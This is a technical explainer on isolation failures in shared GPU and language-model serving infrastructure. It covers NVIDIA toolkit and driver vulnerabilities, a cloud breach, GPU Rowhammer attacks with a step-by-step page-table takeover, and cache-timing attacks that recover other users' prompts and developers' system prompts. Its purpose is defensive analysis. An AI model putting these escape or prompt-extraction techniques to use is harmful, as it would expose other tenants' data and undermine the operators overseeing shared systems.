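A container cannot access a GPU until something adds the GPU's device files and driver libraries to it. On NVIDIA hardware, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit usually does this as the container starts. According to NVIDIA's *Specialized Configurations with Docker*, the toolkit reads an environment variable (a named setting passed to a program) called NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES, which can be set to a list of particular GPUs, "none" or "all".

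NVIDIA's base images, from which many people build GPU containers, set the variable to "all". This is convenient on a machine with one owner but a security problem on a shared machine, where a tenant may write the image and set the variable. The tenant then controls the container's access to the hardware unless the operator overrides the setting.

Kubernetes adds a device plugin, a program on each machine that reports the available GPUs and assigns them to jobs. In a common configuration, the plugin passes the assignment to the toolkit through the same variable. If a job requests one GPU, the plugin replaces the image's "all" with that GPU. If a job requests no GPU, the plugin leaves "all" in place, so the tenant could receive every GPU on the machine.

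To prevent this, the operator sets the plugin to pass its list as file mounts instead, which an image cannot add to itself, and sets the toolkit to ignore the variable in unprivileged containers. Bottlerocket's *nvidia-container-runtime* shows that Bottlerocket, Amazon's version of Linux for running containers, uses both settings by default.

A similar variable, CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES, offers even less protection because it only selects which GPUs a program uses, and the program can change it. NVIDIA's *Advanced Usage* says the variable does not guarantee proper isolation and recommends using device rules, which the operating system kernel enforces. Even with those rules, containers on different GPUs share two device files that are not tied to a particular GPU. Both files give access to the same driver, so a flaw in the driver could still expose one container's tenant to another.

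An attacker who gains access to a neighbour's GPU can share it with the neighbour and, from there, attempt timing attacks or try to read leftover memory. This access does not immediately reveal the neighbour's conversation. By default, the toolkit also supplies NVIDIA's monitoring tool, which shows how busy each visible GPU is and how much of its memory is in use, so an eavesdropper can tell when the victim is active.

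### Why NVIDIA restricts performance counters

GPUs contain counters that record hardware activity, such as the amount of data read from memory. Developers use them to find out why a program is slow. Some counters include the work of every program on the GPU, so anyone who reads them can learn about other users' programs. NVIDIA closed the counters to regular users in response to *Rendered Insecure*, a study of attacks that exploit this. On Linux, a program now needs root or the SYS_ADMIN capability to read them.

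Administrators can lift the restriction on GPU performance counters. Kambli's *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users* explains to customers of the GPU cloud provider Crusoe how to do so by changing the driver's configuration. This is reasonable on a machine used by a single team, but if the users do not trust one another, it gives all of them a side channel that normally requires privilege.

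The restriction also depends on who controls the driver. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) ran a spy program while another program drew five frames of 3D graphics, and examined the counters for NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Some counters covered only the spy's own transfers, but the "total" counters clearly showed the other program's five bursts of data.

A tenant in a virtual machine (VM) usually installs its own GPU driver, and the large cloud providers let the tenant choose the version. Zhang and colleagues point out that the tenant can install an older driver without the restriction, and that the victim does not have to do the same. They tested this on Google Cloud with two VMs that had separate GPUs. An NVLink connection joined the GPUs, but the VMs did not use it to communicate. They used the counters to identify, with an F1 score above 88%, which 3D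 character the victim was drawing.

The attack shows that a tenant with root only in its own VM can sometimes bypass a restriction meant for the whole machine, but not that the counters reveal conversations. The counters might reveal the length of a prompt or reply, because a language model split across several GPUs typically sends data between them for each token. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They used two older GPUs, the P100 and V100, and left later versions of NVLink for future work.

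### Why operators still grant privilege

Docker's own example of a use for the privileged setting is running Docker inside a container, as many systems for building and testing software do. On GPU servers, a container that installs the GPU driver has to load code into the operating system kernel. A monitoring program may need the performance counters or the host's process list. Fast networking, which copies data directly between the memories of different machines, needs the network card's device files and permission to lock memory in place. When such a program fails with a "permission denied" error, turning on the privileged setting is often the quickest way to make it work.

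Most of these jobs need far less. Docker recommends granting individual devices and capabilities instead:

- Running a model needs only the GPU's device files and driver libraries, which the toolkit adds to an ordinary container.
- Fast networking usually works with the network card's devices and IPC_LOCK, the capability for locking memory.
- Changing network interfaces takes NET_ADMIN.
- The operator can install the GPU driver on the host before any tenant arrives, so that no container has to load it.

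Performance counters are harder to handle because SYS_ADMIN also grants many other privileges. The safest option is to give SYS_ADMIN to one monitoring program that the operator trusts and never to tenants. That program is then a valuable target, since an attacker who takes it over gains its access.

To run containers inside containers, the operator can use a sandbox that separates the workload from the host's operating system kernel. gVisor does this with a substitute kernel, and Kata Containers gives each workload a small virtual machine. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* note that restricting privilege matters less in such a sandbox, though the protection depends heavily on the kind of sandbox.

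### Rootless containers and user namespaces

Docker's daemon can also run without root, in rootless mode. Red Hat explains that a container started this way cannot have more privilege than the user who started it, even with the privileged setting on. The container therefore cannot read another tenant's files unless that user can.

Rootless mode relies on user namespaces, which map root inside a container to an ordinary user outside it. The container's capabilities then apply only to resources that belong to its own namespace. An operator can also turn on user namespaces while the daemon still runs as root. Docker has supported this for years but leaves it off by default, and operators who enable it can still exempt individual containers.

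Rootless containers protect tenants from each other only if each tenant's containers run under a different user account. They also do little to prevent attacks through the GPU, because NVIDIA's driver normally lets every user on a machine open the GPU's device files. A rootless container with those files can run the same timing attacks as any other program.

### Admission policies

Operators of large platforms cannot check every container by hand, but Kubernetes can apply an admission policy, a set of rules that rejects unsafe settings before a container starts. Kubernetes defines three standard security levels for pods, the small groups of containers that it starts together.

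| Level | What it does | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Restricts nothing | Infrastructure run by trusted users |
| Baseline | Forbids privileged containers, host namespaces, host paths and most added capabilities | Ordinary applications |
| Restricted | Adds to Baseline: no root user, a mandatory system call filter, and removal of every capability except, optionally, one for low-numbered network ports | Security-critical applications and less trusted users |

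Baseline already rules out the substitutes for the privileged setting. Its ban on host paths covers the Docker socket, which is a file on the host. It lets pods add only 13 capabilities, Docker's 14 defaults without NET_RAW. But this rule applies only to capabilities a pod requests, so the software that starts a container may still give it NET_RAW. Restricted prevents this by requiring every container to drop all its capabilities first.

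These levels offer no protection until the operator enforces them. Kubernetes applies them separately to each of its namespaces, which are named groups of jobs, unrelated to Linux namespaces. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise, warns that a namespace without a label is in effect privileged unless the operator has set a stricter default for the whole cluster. Some platforms enforce the levels with a separate tool, such as Kyverno, whose use at Giant Swarm is described in the company's *Security policy enforcement*.

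None of the three levels controls environment variables or which GPUs a pod may use. A pod can meet every rule of the Restricted level and still request all the GPUs through NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES. Whether it gets them depends on how the operator configured the toolkit.

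## How an ordinary container can break into its host

An admission policy can stop an operator from mistakenly giving a tenant control of the host. It does not help if a flaw in the software that starts the container, or in the driver underneath it, lets the tenant take control. Such a container escape gives the attacker the same access to the host as the privileged setting does.

GPU containers offer more ways to attack the host than other containers do. A program that uses the GPU needs libraries that match the host's driver version, which the builder of a container image (the packaged files from which a container starts) cannot know in advance. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit therefore adds these libraries as each container starts, and it needs root privileges to do so. The running containers all send commands to one driver in the host's operating system kernel. The GPU can also read and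 write host memory, so an attacker who controls the GPU may be able to reach the host through it.

### Tricking the toolkit into exposing the host's files

Researchers at Wiz investigated whether a shared GPU could give one customer access to another's models, prompts or datasets. They examined NVIDIA's driver modules and developer tools, then saw so many possible ways to attack the Container Toolkit that they put the GPU research aside to study the toolkit.

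The toolkit is a good target because it handles files chosen by the tenant while running with root privileges. An image can contain symbolic links, which redirect a program from one path to another. If the toolkit follows one while it can still access the host's file system, a path that seems to stay inside the container can lead out of it. Checking the path first helps only if the path still leads to the same place when the toolkit uses it.

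CVE-2024-0132 is a flaw in this gap between checking and using. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, a specially made image could gain access to the host's file system when the toolkit ran with its default settings. An attacker with that access could look for logged prompts or use the Docker socket to start a privileged container.

NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), a government alert, lists the affected versions as 1.16.1 and earlier of the toolkit, and 24.6.1 and earlier of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes machines. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* gives the severity as 9 out of 10, while OSV lists 8.3. The lower score assumes that the attack is complex and that someone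 other than the attacker must act, presumably by running the image. AI clouds routinely run customers' images, so the higher score seems more realistic for them.

Wiz kept its first description vague during a long embargo to give NVIDIA and the cloud providers time to fix the problem. The fix was incomplete. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* warns that systems with the September update could still be open to a container escape. The remaining flaw has its own number, CVE-2025-23359, so an operator who installed the first update and considered CVE-2024-0132 fixed could have stayed exposed without knowing it.

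Ben-Sasson and Riancho reached the prompt queue at Replicate and the cluster credentials at Paperspace through NVIDIA's container software, which shows how much an attacker can gain from one escape at an AI provider.

### Getting the toolkit to run the attacker's code

Wiz found a more direct route in 2025. The toolkit uses hooks, small programs that run at fixed moments while a container starts. AWS describes CVE-2025-23266 as a flaw in some of these hooks that lets an attacker run code with elevated permissions. A hook ran as root on the host but took some of its settings from the container image, including one that can tell a program to load an extra library. An attacker could use that setting to make the hook load their own library from the image and run it as root. The container's restrictions didn't prevent this because the hook ran outside them.

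NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced the fix in July 2025. The flaw's severity is 9.0 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025). A version table from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, lists every toolkit version up to 1.17.7 as affected and 1.17.8 as fixed.

CVE-2024-0132 did not affect toolkits that used CDI, a standard format for describing which devices a container should get. But in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, the 2025 flaw was present only if they used CDI. Anyone who had switched to CDI to avoid the earlier flaw, and had not updated since, was therefore exposed to the later one.

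The same NVIDIA update fixed CVE-2025-23267, a flaw that let a crafted image make another hook follow a link to the wrong place. AWS lists tampering and denial of service as possible effects, but not data disclosure, so the flaw matters less for eavesdropping. It shows that malicious links were still a problem for the toolkit after the 2024 fix.

Toolkit versions 1.17.8 and later include fixes for all of these flaws. Wiz notes that users of an older GPU Operator can install the patched toolkit without upgrading the Operator. A test in 2026 still found unpatched toolkits in use.

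### Flaws in the driver that all containers share

The toolkit finishes most of its work before the tenant's program starts, but the driver takes commands from that program for as long as it runs. Docker's system call filter has to let these commands through because GPU programs can't run without them.

Quarkslab, a French security firm, found two bugs in the open-source version of NVIDIA's Linux driver. Its researchers demonstrated that an attacker who controlled an unprivileged process could read and write the operating system kernel's memory. Most of the driver's commands are open to unprivileged users because NVIDIA's own libraries send them from ordinary programs. NVIDIA began distributing this version in 2022 and has recommended it for consumer and server hardware since 2024.

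Quarkslab describes a process on the host, but a GPU container receives the same kind of device files and can send the same kind of commands. An escape through the driver is worse for the victim than one that only exposes the host's files, because an attacker who can write to the operating system kernel's memory can alter the driver and so reach every tenant's KV cache.

Such flaws turn up regularly. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes CVE-2025-33219, an arithmetic error in the Linux driver that could let an attacker run code with higher privileges or read protected data. The error affected four branches of the driver and scored 7.8 out of 10 for severity. The article also describes a flaw that might let a malicious virtual machine compromise its hypervisor.

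### The breach at NHN Cloud

Wiz, Trend Micro and Quarkslab reported flaws that they had found themselves. In December 2026, NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, said that attackers had exploited flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to break into its systems.

ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), which draws on a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, summarizes the notice NHN Cloud published on December 6. The attackers breached containers in the company's Gwangju region and installed malware. On a compromised hypervisor, the company found traces of outside communication involving some customers' machines. It blocked the attackers' IP addresses, shut off the programming interface of a compromised management tool, and reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency.

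The first recorded attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on November 29, according to TMTPost's Chinese report *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* ("Nvidia GPUs reported to have vulnerabilities"). The Gwangju data centre opened in October 2023 and is a key part of NHN Cloud's AI infrastructure. Most of its AI chips are from Nvidia.

NHN Cloud has not said which driver flaws the attackers used. NVIDIA had published five serious flaws on September 30, but nobody outside the investigation knows whether the attackers used any of those. NHN Cloud is still working out when the attackers broke in, as opposed to when they first tried.

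NHN Cloud has also not confirmed that any personal data left its systems. *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers the same breach for TechRadar, which also gave the story a headline saying that the company reports no stolen data. That headline goes too far, because not confirming a theft does not rule one out. ThreatRoundup adds that NHN Cloud is sending affected customers separate notices about data leaks.

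An intruder who controls a hypervisor can normally read the memory of the virtual machines on it, including any prompts they are processing. No one has reported that this happened in the NHN Cloud breach, but the breach is evidence that attackers now use GPU drivers to get into clouds.

### How repeated reading changes a neighbour's memory

An attacker can also break out of a container without a bug in the toolkit or the driver, by flipping bits in the GPU's memory. The memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge, and the charges are arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly makes the charges in neighboring rows leak faster. If enough charge leaks before the chip next refreshes a row, a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. This effect, called Rowhammer, has affected ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first study to produce it on a separate NVIDIA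 graphics card, an RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory.

Memory chips try to defend themselves. They watch for rows with unusually many accesses and refresh the neighbours early. Attackers get around this by reading many decoy rows as well, so that the chip loses track of the rows that matter. The decoys use up time, though, and the attacker does not have much of it. A GDDR6 chip refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds, in steps about 1.9 microseconds apart. An attacker who reads the important row once per step gets this many reads before the neighbouring row is safe again:

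32 ms ÷ 1.9 µs = about 16,800 reads

Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, found that vulnerable cells on RTX A6000 cards typically first flipped after about 11,000 reads. That leaves attackers little margin, which helps explain why *GPUHammer* produced only eight flips in the four sections of memory it tested. Hu and colleagues placed the important reads on both sides of the target row and attacked several sections at once. Their method averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte across the vulnerable cards, compared with 44 with the earlier method on the same hardware.

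### From one wrong bit to all of the GPU's memory

To read someone else's data, the attacker needs to cause a bit flip in a page table. A random flip in a model's weights may make its answers worse, but it doesn't expose any data.

Every program on the GPU uses virtual addresses. The GPU looks these up in a page table, which gives the real location of each page of memory and keeps one program's memory separate from another's. The page tables are stored in the GPU's memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits. One wrong bit in an entry makes it point to a different page. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports one flip where the new page was 16 MB from the old one and another where it was 32 GB away.

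A single redirected page is of limited use, because the attacker cannot choose where it leads. *GPUBreach* therefore makes the page table entry point to another of the attacker's own page tables:

1. The attacker tests the GPU's memory in advance to find bits that flip reliably.
2. The attacker fills the GPU's memory and frees selected parts of it, so that the driver puts a new page table on top of a weak bit. Small delays in memory requests show when the driver is about to create one.
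3. The attacker hammers the neighbouring rows until the bit flips, and checks where the altered entry now leads. If it leads somewhere useless, the attacker rearranges the pages and tries again.
4. When the entry leads to a page that the attacker owns, the attacker frees that page and gets the driver to put a second page table there.

The attacker can now edit the second table like any other data and make its entries point to any page in the GPU's memory. The search for weak bits took about 21 hours on an RTX A6000 and turned up nine suitable ones. After that, the attack took 17 seconds on average.

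The attack requires only the ability to run ordinary GPU programs, which any GPU container has. Lin and colleagues say it works while other programs use the same GPU, whether those programs take turns or run at the same time through MPS. They list its effect under MIG as unknown. The attack needs unified memory, a feature that moves data automatically between the GPU and the host, to place page tables. It does not work where the operator has disabled this feature, as in some virtual GPU setups.

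### Whether anyone recovered a conversation

Neither *GPUBreach* nor *GDDRHammer* recovered a conversation with a language model. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues stole secret encryption keys from another program on the GPU. Each key was in memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, and the attack captured it in 44 of 1,000 attempts. They also copied language model weights from a running server and used simple statistics to identify the model family, such as Llama 3 or Mistral, even for fine-tuned models.

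Hu and colleagues had a victim program put a secret value in the host's main memory, and their attacker read and changed the value. This took 63 seconds on average, not counting the search for weak bits. The victim program printed the secret's address, so the test did not show how an attacker would find interesting data among many gigabytes of memory.

A third attack from 2026, GeForge, corrupts a higher level of the page table. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a report that GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an RTX A6000. The GeForge demonstration ends with a root shell on the host, according to *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs*, a summary by the security company Positive Technologies. That summary doesn't mention any recovered conversation either.

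These attacks would very likely gain enough access to recover a conversation. The KV cache is in the same memory as the keys and weights that Lin and colleagues copied, and it stays there far longer than 0.6 milliseconds. They could copy 2 MB in 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds, so copying the one-gibibyte cache of an 8,192-token conversation with Llama 3 8B would take about a tenth of a second. The attacker would still have to find the right blocks, put them in order and match the cached keys to tokens with a copy of the model, though root on the host would make all of this unnecessary.

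### What the IOMMU prevents

Each page table entry on an NVIDIA GPU has a few bits that indicate whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. An attacker who can edit a page table can change these bits to make the GPU read host memory instead of its own.

The IOMMU is a hardware unit that restricts which parts of host memory a device can access. *GDDRHammer* and GeForge can take over the host only if it is off. With the IOMMU on, they could still read other tenants' data in the GPU's own memory, because the IOMMU doesn't control access to that memory.

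*GPUBreach* reaches the host even with the IOMMU on. The GPU still needs write access to some buffers in host memory to send messages to its driver. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver uses values from these buffers without checking them. The attacker writes a false message length to make the driver copy too much data and overwrite memory beyond the buffer, and eventually gains root. The IOMMU does not prevent this because the driver itself overwrites the memory. The attack also requires certain kernel addresses, which the attacker must learn through some other leak.

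The driver problem does not depend on the type of graphics card. Lin and colleagues confirmed it on a laptop GPU and on an L4, a server card, but had to simulate the bit flips because neither card produced real ones. They reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025.

### Error correction and other kinds of memory

NVIDIA's main advice for defending against Rowhammer is to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards, ECC can repair one wrong bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two, but three can go undetected. It takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows some programs by up to 10%, so many operators leave it off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out GPUs such as the RTX A6000 with ECC off by default.

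ECC stopped the attacks known in early 2026, which produced too few flips to get two or three into one group. That changed in September, when *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to read the important rows far more often than the decoys, at up to 6.6 times the earlier rate. In the calculation above, this would raise 16,800 reads to about 110,000. With ECC off, the number of flips rose to 114,488 per gigabyte on the RTX A6000 and 377,552 on the RTX A5000. The complete attack on an A6000, including the search for weak bits, took about a minute instead of 22 hours.

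The researchers tested only one A6000 with ECC on, because the cloud provider that rented them the other cards did not let them turn ECC on. In four sections of memory, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. The missed error was enough to gain root on the host, even with the IOMMU on. Some of the detected errors were also useful, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down the running programs after detecting one, and in that time the attacker's program can use the altered page table. This version of the attack takes over the host only if the IOMMU is off.

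ECC still makes the attack much harder. Finding suitable errors took four days, and a mistake during the search can crash the GPU, which an operator is likely to notice. The attacker was also alone on the GPU in the test, so it did not show that someone could steal another user's data with ECC on.

| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Demonstrated result | Takes over the host with the IOMMU on | Works with ECC on |
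|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000; none of 8 RTX 6000 Ada | Reading and changing a planted secret in host memory | No | No |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Root on the host | No | No |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Stolen keys and model weights; root on the host | Yes | No |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Root on the host | Yes, with an error that ECC misses | Yes, on one A6000 |

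The cards with bit flips are all workstation or consumer models from one generation, Ampere. The largest language models mostly run on data-centre GPUs such as the H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a different type built from stacked chips. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the one HBM card they tested, the A30, or on several newer cards, including the L4 and L40, which data centres use to run models.

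However, Hu and colleagues cite earlier research that produced Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips, so this type of memory is not immune. Defences differ between chips, and an attack pattern that fails on one may only need adjusting to succeed. For now, the risk is greatest at smaller providers that rent out workstation cards and at companies or universities that share such cards between users. People who only send prompts to a serving engine cannot carry out these attacks.

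In the longer term, NVIDIA could change the driver to keep page tables away from users' data and check every value it receives from the GPU. *GPUBreach* recommends both changes. An operator can already turn on ECC and the IOMMU, and watch the GPU's count of corrected errors for a sudden rise. *GPUThor* warns that this counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, so an alarm has to go off early. Passing a whole GPU through to each tenant's virtual machine is safer still, because a program that escapes its container then reaches only that tenant's virtual machine.

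## Guessing other users' prompts from a shared cache

If a serving engine reuses one user's KV cache for another user's request, the second reply starts sooner when both prompts begin with the same text. An attacker with an ordinary account can therefore guess how another user's prompt begins, send that guess, and time the reply. A faster start means that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

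### How a cache hit confirms a guess

vLLM cuts each prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and gives each block an identifier. It computes the identifier with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. Different data practically never produce the same code. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the rule for blocks of B tokens as follows:

h₀ = H(first B tokens)

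hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, next B tokens)

H is the hash function and hⱼ is the identifier of block j. Each identifier depends on the one before it, and therefore on everything in the prompt up to that point. Two prompts that differ in their first word have no identifiers in common, even if the rest is the same.

When a request arrives, the engine looks up the request's block identifiers in order. It reuses the stored keys and values until it reaches an identifier it cannot find, then runs prefill on the remaining tokens. Suppose a victim has sent a 48-token prompt, which fills three blocks. If an attacker's prompt starts with the same 40 tokens, the engine reuses the first two blocks and computes the rest. The identifiers do not include who sent the prompt, so the engine reuses blocks regardless of which user they came from.

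Such a match, or cache hit, shortens the time to first token, the delay before the reply begins. On an NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre GPU, Addagada measured 149.6 milliseconds for a 2,119-token prompt the engine had not seen and 32.8 milliseconds once it was cached. The attacker can keep each test short and cheap by requesting a single-token reply.

A hit confirms that someone sent the guessed text, but not who. After a miss, the engine caches the attacker's wrong guess, so sending it again produces a hit whether or not anyone else ever sent it. To repeat a measurement, the attacker must first empty the cache, which also removes the victim's prompt.

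### How many guesses a search takes

Suppose the attacker knows how a prompt begins but not the next n tokens, and the model's vocabulary has V tokens. If the cache gives a signal only when all n tokens are right, the attacker may need V^n guesses. For a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and a block of 16:

152,000^16 ≈ 10^83 guesses

If the attacker can test each token separately, the number of guesses at each position adds up instead of multiplying:

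16 × 152,000 ≈ 2.4 million guesses

A language model can shorten the search by suggesting likely next tokens. With ten candidates for each position in a 16-token block, an attacker needs at most 160 guesses if they can test tokens one at a time, but up to 10^16 if they must test the whole block at once.

The difficulty of guessing a prompt therefore depends heavily on the cache's design. SGLang stores prompts in a tree that branches wherever two of them diverge, so it can match them token by token. vLLM matches only whole blocks of tokens. Addagada found that vLLM 0.26.0 no longer accepts blocks of one token.

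Large blocks protect only text that the attacker cannot narrow down. Many applications put users' details into a fixed template, such as a request to show the transactions for a certain account. An attacker who uses the same application may know every word except the account number. There are 10^8 possible eight-digit numbers, but far fewer to try if the attacker knows which digits identify the branch. Checking whether a particular account number is in the cache takes a single request, whatever the block size. The template helps less if another unknown detail falls in the same block, because the attacker must then guess both together.

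### Three attacks on test servers

*I Know What You Asked*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, presented an attack called PROMPTPEEK at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The attack relies on the order in which replies come back, though later papers often describe it as a timing attack. By default, SGLang first served whichever waiting request had the longest match in the cache.

A language model on the attacker's own machine guesses the next token of the victim's prompt. The attacker sends a group of filler requests to keep the engine busy, then requests containing the guesses, then more filler. Every request starts with the part of the prompt the attacker already knows, and the filler requests all end in the same unlikely token. Once the engine has processed the first few filler requests, the rest match the cache for one more token than a wrong guess does. A correct guess matches for the same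 number of tokens as the filler, because the victim's prompt is in the cache. The engine handles longer matches first, so it answers the correct guess between the two groups of filler and the wrong guesses last.

Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 95% for an attacker who knows nothing about the prompt, but they count partly recovered prompts as successes. PROMPTPEEK recovered about 81% of the prompts in full. The full recovery rate rose to almost 99% for an attacker who knew the template. In one example, PROMPTPEEK needed 60 guesses to find the gender, age, weight and height that a user had entered into a fitness template. Unusual words were much harder to guess. The token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

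These counts exclude filler requests. Each group of filler has to be larger than the engine's maximum batch, which was 16 requests in the tests. The tests that counted guesses sent them one at a time, so each guess needed at least 34 filler requests. At an average of 1,234 guesses, a role-playing prompt would require more than 40,000 requests, and a provider would almost certainly notice that many.

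Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, measured the delay itself to try to recover system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer puts before every user's message. They estimated that one cached token saves only about 0.45 milliseconds on a model with 70 billion parameters. A single measurement identified 88% of cache hits but mistook 10% of misses for hits. With ten measurements, these figures improved to 99% and 0.3%.

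To repeat a measurement, Song and colleagues flushed the cache with unrelated requests, then used the victim's application to make it load its system prompt again. An attacker cannot make another person resend a private message, so this method does not carry over directly to ordinary chats. The attack also recovered only about 12 tokens on average, even for the more successful half of the 200 prompts. The longest recovered passage was 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests.

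*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on vLLM, which matches whole blocks. The victim used a medical service with a template of six fields, including age, disease history and symptoms. The attacker knew the template and had learned from about 16,000 similar records which details tend to occur together. The attacker guessed one field at a time and used each correct guess to narrow down the next. For example, age and gender make some diseases more likely, and a disease makes certain symptoms more likely.

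Zheng and colleagues limited the attacker to five minutes, 5,000 requests a minute and the available cache space. Trying words and combinations of words found the most diseases, while a simpler statistical method recovered complete inputs most often. Without the limits, the word-based method recovered 49% of complete inputs instead of 9.5%, but it needed about 500,000 attempts on average. A language model trained to guess the fields succeeded in 10% of cases without the limits and in none with them, because it needed too many attempts.

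| Attack | Engine and model | What the attacker knew | What it recovered | Average number of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | SGLang, Llama 2 13B | Nothing about the prompt | 1,075 of 1,333 prompts in full, 236 in part | 1,502 to 4,843 per prompt, by type of prompt, without filler |
| Wu and colleagues | SGLang, Llama 2 13B | The template | Users' entries in 1,318 of 1,333 prompts in full, 9 in part | 948 to 3,115 per prompt, without filler |
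| Song and colleagues | SGLang, compressed Llama 2 70B | Many similar system prompts | Short openings of system prompts, with 89.0% accuracy | 111 per recovered token |
| Zheng and colleagues | vLLM, Llama 2 70B | The template and similar patient records | 62% of diseases; 12.5% of complete inputs | About 2,250 for diseases; about 1,090 for complete inputs |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the attackers had different aims and began with different knowledge. Song and colleagues took their test prompts from the same collection they used to train their guessing model, as did Zheng and colleagues for some of their tests. Real users' prompts might be harder for these two attacks to guess.

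### Caches that match by meaning

Some applications use a semantic cache, which stores finished replies. If a new question is close enough in meaning to an earlier one, the application returns the earlier reply without running the model. A hit takes milliseconds instead of seconds, and the attacker can get one without knowing the victim's exact words.

Song and colleagues tested this attack on GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. The attacker tried to find out whether anyone had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. The attacker detected 81.4% of such requests with one question and 95.4% with five differently worded questions. With five questions, however, the attack gave a false alarm in 15.2% of cases where the victim had asked about the same person but a different illness.

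Zheng and colleagues applied a similar attack to legal questions, also on GPTCache. They recovered the meaning of 43% to 100% of the victims' questions, depending on the area of law. Such an attack can reveal that someone is asking about a divorce or a criminal charge, but it does not identify that person.

A developer can add a semantic cache to an application built on any model, so users cannot learn from the model provider's privacy policy whether an application has one. Song and colleagues suggest replacing names, email addresses and similar details with placeholders before the cache compares questions. This step added about 6 milliseconds in their prototype. The placeholders would hide whom a question was about but not its topic.

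### What an audit of commercial services found

All the prompt recoveries in the table took place on servers the researchers ran themselves. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 to find out whether commercial services also shared caches between customers.

The researchers used two accounts on each service. The "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the "attacker" account sent one with the same first 95%. They compared the response times for the attacker's matching prompts with those for entirely new random prompts, using 250 measurements of each. They accepted a difference as real only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. Each test cost less than nine dollars.

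Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers. Customers in different organizations shared a cache at seven of them: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, they shared it for a model that turns text into numbers for search, rather than a chat model. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, only users in the same organization shared a cache, as both companies' documentation stated.

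The audit did not recover anyone's prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to extract text token by token but could not reliably detect one additional cached token over the internet. The signal was fairly steady for prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens and disappeared for very short ones. An attacker could therefore have checked whether someone had sent a particular long document to an affected service, but would have struggled to read an unknown message.

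Gu and colleagues told the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or explaining their caching in their documentation. OpenAI fixed the model for search. Song and colleagues had reported a timing difference in GPT-4o mini to OpenAI. By late December, they found that the difference was no longer stable, although caching still worked. They suspect that OpenAI had begun to disguise the timing.

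People can share a cache even when each account has its own. Song and colleagues built an application that summarized documents with DeepSeek's commercial service. It sent all its users' requests through one developer account, as such applications usually do, so DeepSeek treated them as a single customer. One user of the application could tell which of 200 known documents another had uploaded, detecting 89% of the uploaded documents with 5% false alarms.

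The audit had found no timing difference at DeepSeek, probably because its prompts had only 5,000 tokens. Song and colleagues tested documents of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, for which caching saved much more time. A company that builds an application on someone else's model has to separate its own users, because the model provider usually cannot tell them apart.

### How the signal weakens on a busy server

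Most of the laboratory attacks ran on servers with little other traffic. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) repeated a version of Song and colleagues' attack with one request running at a time, which favoured the attacker. The attack identified the next word in 92.4% of cases on a model with 14 billion parameters, but in only 6.2% on a model with 1.8 billion. A small model processes a token so quickly that caching it saves hardly any time.

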